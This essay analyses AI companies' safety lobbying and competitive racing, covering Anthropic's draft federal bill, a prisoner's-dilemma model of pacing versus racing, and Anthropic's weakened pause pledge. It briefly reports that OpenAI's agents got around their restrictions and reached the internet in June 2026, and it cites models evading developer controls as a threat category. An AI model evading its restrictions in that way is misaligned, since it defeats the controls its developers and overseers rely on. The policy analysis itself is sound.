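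A company's lobbying is better evidence of whose interests its policy serves, because a bill has to specify what the government may do to the company. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a model's development, release or internal use on its own authority. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

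Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require developers to test their models, publish reports and submit to independent evaluation. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that the government could not regulate a model likely to kill only a few people, but it is right that the government could not block such a model. A regulator who had learned in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions would have struggled to show an imminent billion-dollar loss, and so could not have stopped the tests.

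The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than a rival bill already before the House of Representatives.

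Six weeks later Amodei proposed something much stricter. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to, that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits. This is the opposite of the bargain in Illinois's SB 3444.

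By then Bullock had lost patience. He agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal bill it had supported did none of what Amodei described. He said that nobody could constrain the company under the October draft, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier praise. But he proposed a fair test, in which someone writes the law that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

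Some of the harshest criticism of the November plan came from people who fear superintelligence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that it could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing dangerous work under official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. One can therefore believe the companies' warnings and still think their remedies serve their own interests.

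### Why two companies both race

A simple game shows how the competitive pressure that the July letter describes produces a coordination failure. Two companies each decide whether to pace their work, leaving time for safety, or to race. The numbers are invented. Each pair lists Company A's result first, and higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

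If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a government takes 2 points from any company that races, racing alone gives a company 2 points instead of 4, and racing together gives each company 0 instead of 2. A then does better by pacing, getting 3 instead of 2 if B paces and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both companies pace and neither is penalised. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough, because without a penalty a company gains only 1 point by racing.

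A penalty for racing works only if someone can discover that a company is racing, show which company it is and make it pay. A levy on every developer, whether it raced or not, would leave each company's choice about racing unchanged. Describing the race as something that is simply happening to the industry therefore leaves out who is racing, which is the information a penalty depends on.

Promises alone don't change the payoffs. If both companies have promised to pace, each can still gain a point by racing. Repeating the game can help if each company will pace only until the other races. A company that breaks the agreement then gains 1 point once and loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the company values a point in each round at least half as much as a point in the round before. But each company must be able to see what the other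 is doing, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make that possible. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, haven't shown them everything an employee would see. Recursive self-improvement would create another problem, because if a brief lead could settle the whole contest, there might be no later rounds in which to punish a company that cheated.

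Rivals who agree to slow down may also break competition law, since cartels make similar agreements to keep prices high. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this difficulty when he signed the letter, and Amodei accepts that some coordination will need government support. An agreement that protected profits could be worded almost the same as one that protected the public, which is a reason for the government to set the terms.

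The table shows only the companies' own results. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely, most of the loss falls on people who aren't players in the game. The numbers also depend on what executives care about. Those who fear extinction should not value racing alone at 4, because they would die too. If they valued it at only 2.5, each company would prefer to pace if it trusted the other to do so too. Reliable inspection might then be enough, without any penalty. Executives who predict a serious chance of extinction but still act as if racing alone were the best outcome have to explain why.

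### "If we stop, others will not"

A company that does not slow down usually defends itself by saying that its rivals would carry on without it. Competition explains the company's choice if it would have chosen differently without rivals, but the company needs to show more than that to excuse the choice. If a haulage firm tells its drivers to speed because its competitors do, competition explains the order, but a court would not accept that as an excuse after a crash.

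Competitive pressure excuses a company only if it could not have taken a safer course and still competed. The race may explain why OpenAI hurried to restart its tests on 7 July, but the company would hardly have lost by spending a few more days closing the agents' routes to the internet. It should also have tried to change the rules that reward racing, because a firm that complains of competitive pressure while lobbying against penalties helps to maintain that pressure. OpenAI's part in starting the race also counts against it. Alexander retells a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired the lawyer Page Hedley as an adviser. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

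Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a harder case. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game, the old pledge committed Anthropic to pacing even if it ended up with 1 point while its rival got 4. The new policy commits it to pacing only when it is far enough ahead to absorb the delay.

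The race explains this change well but only partly excuses it. A company that stopped alone might lose its influence over the others without making anyone safer, and Anthropic has asked for rules that would bind all of them. But if every developer promised to pause only with a comfortable lead, none would pause in a close race, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. The new condition also makes it harder to hold the company to its pledge. Outsiders once had to judge only whether the safeguards were adequate. Now they must also judge whether Anthropic's lead was significant, and Anthropic and its competitors hold much of the evidence on that.

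Anthropic slowed down alone in November, which weakens the excuse further. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about an eighth of even a 12-month lead. Unlike the players in the game, a real company can choose how much to slow down, so its inability to stop does not show that it cannot delay. The delay was modest by another measure, since METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

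Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That sounds like the pledge Anthropic gave up in February, without the condition about competitors. thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Anthropic itself will decide in January whether its safety work has gone well enough to begin training.
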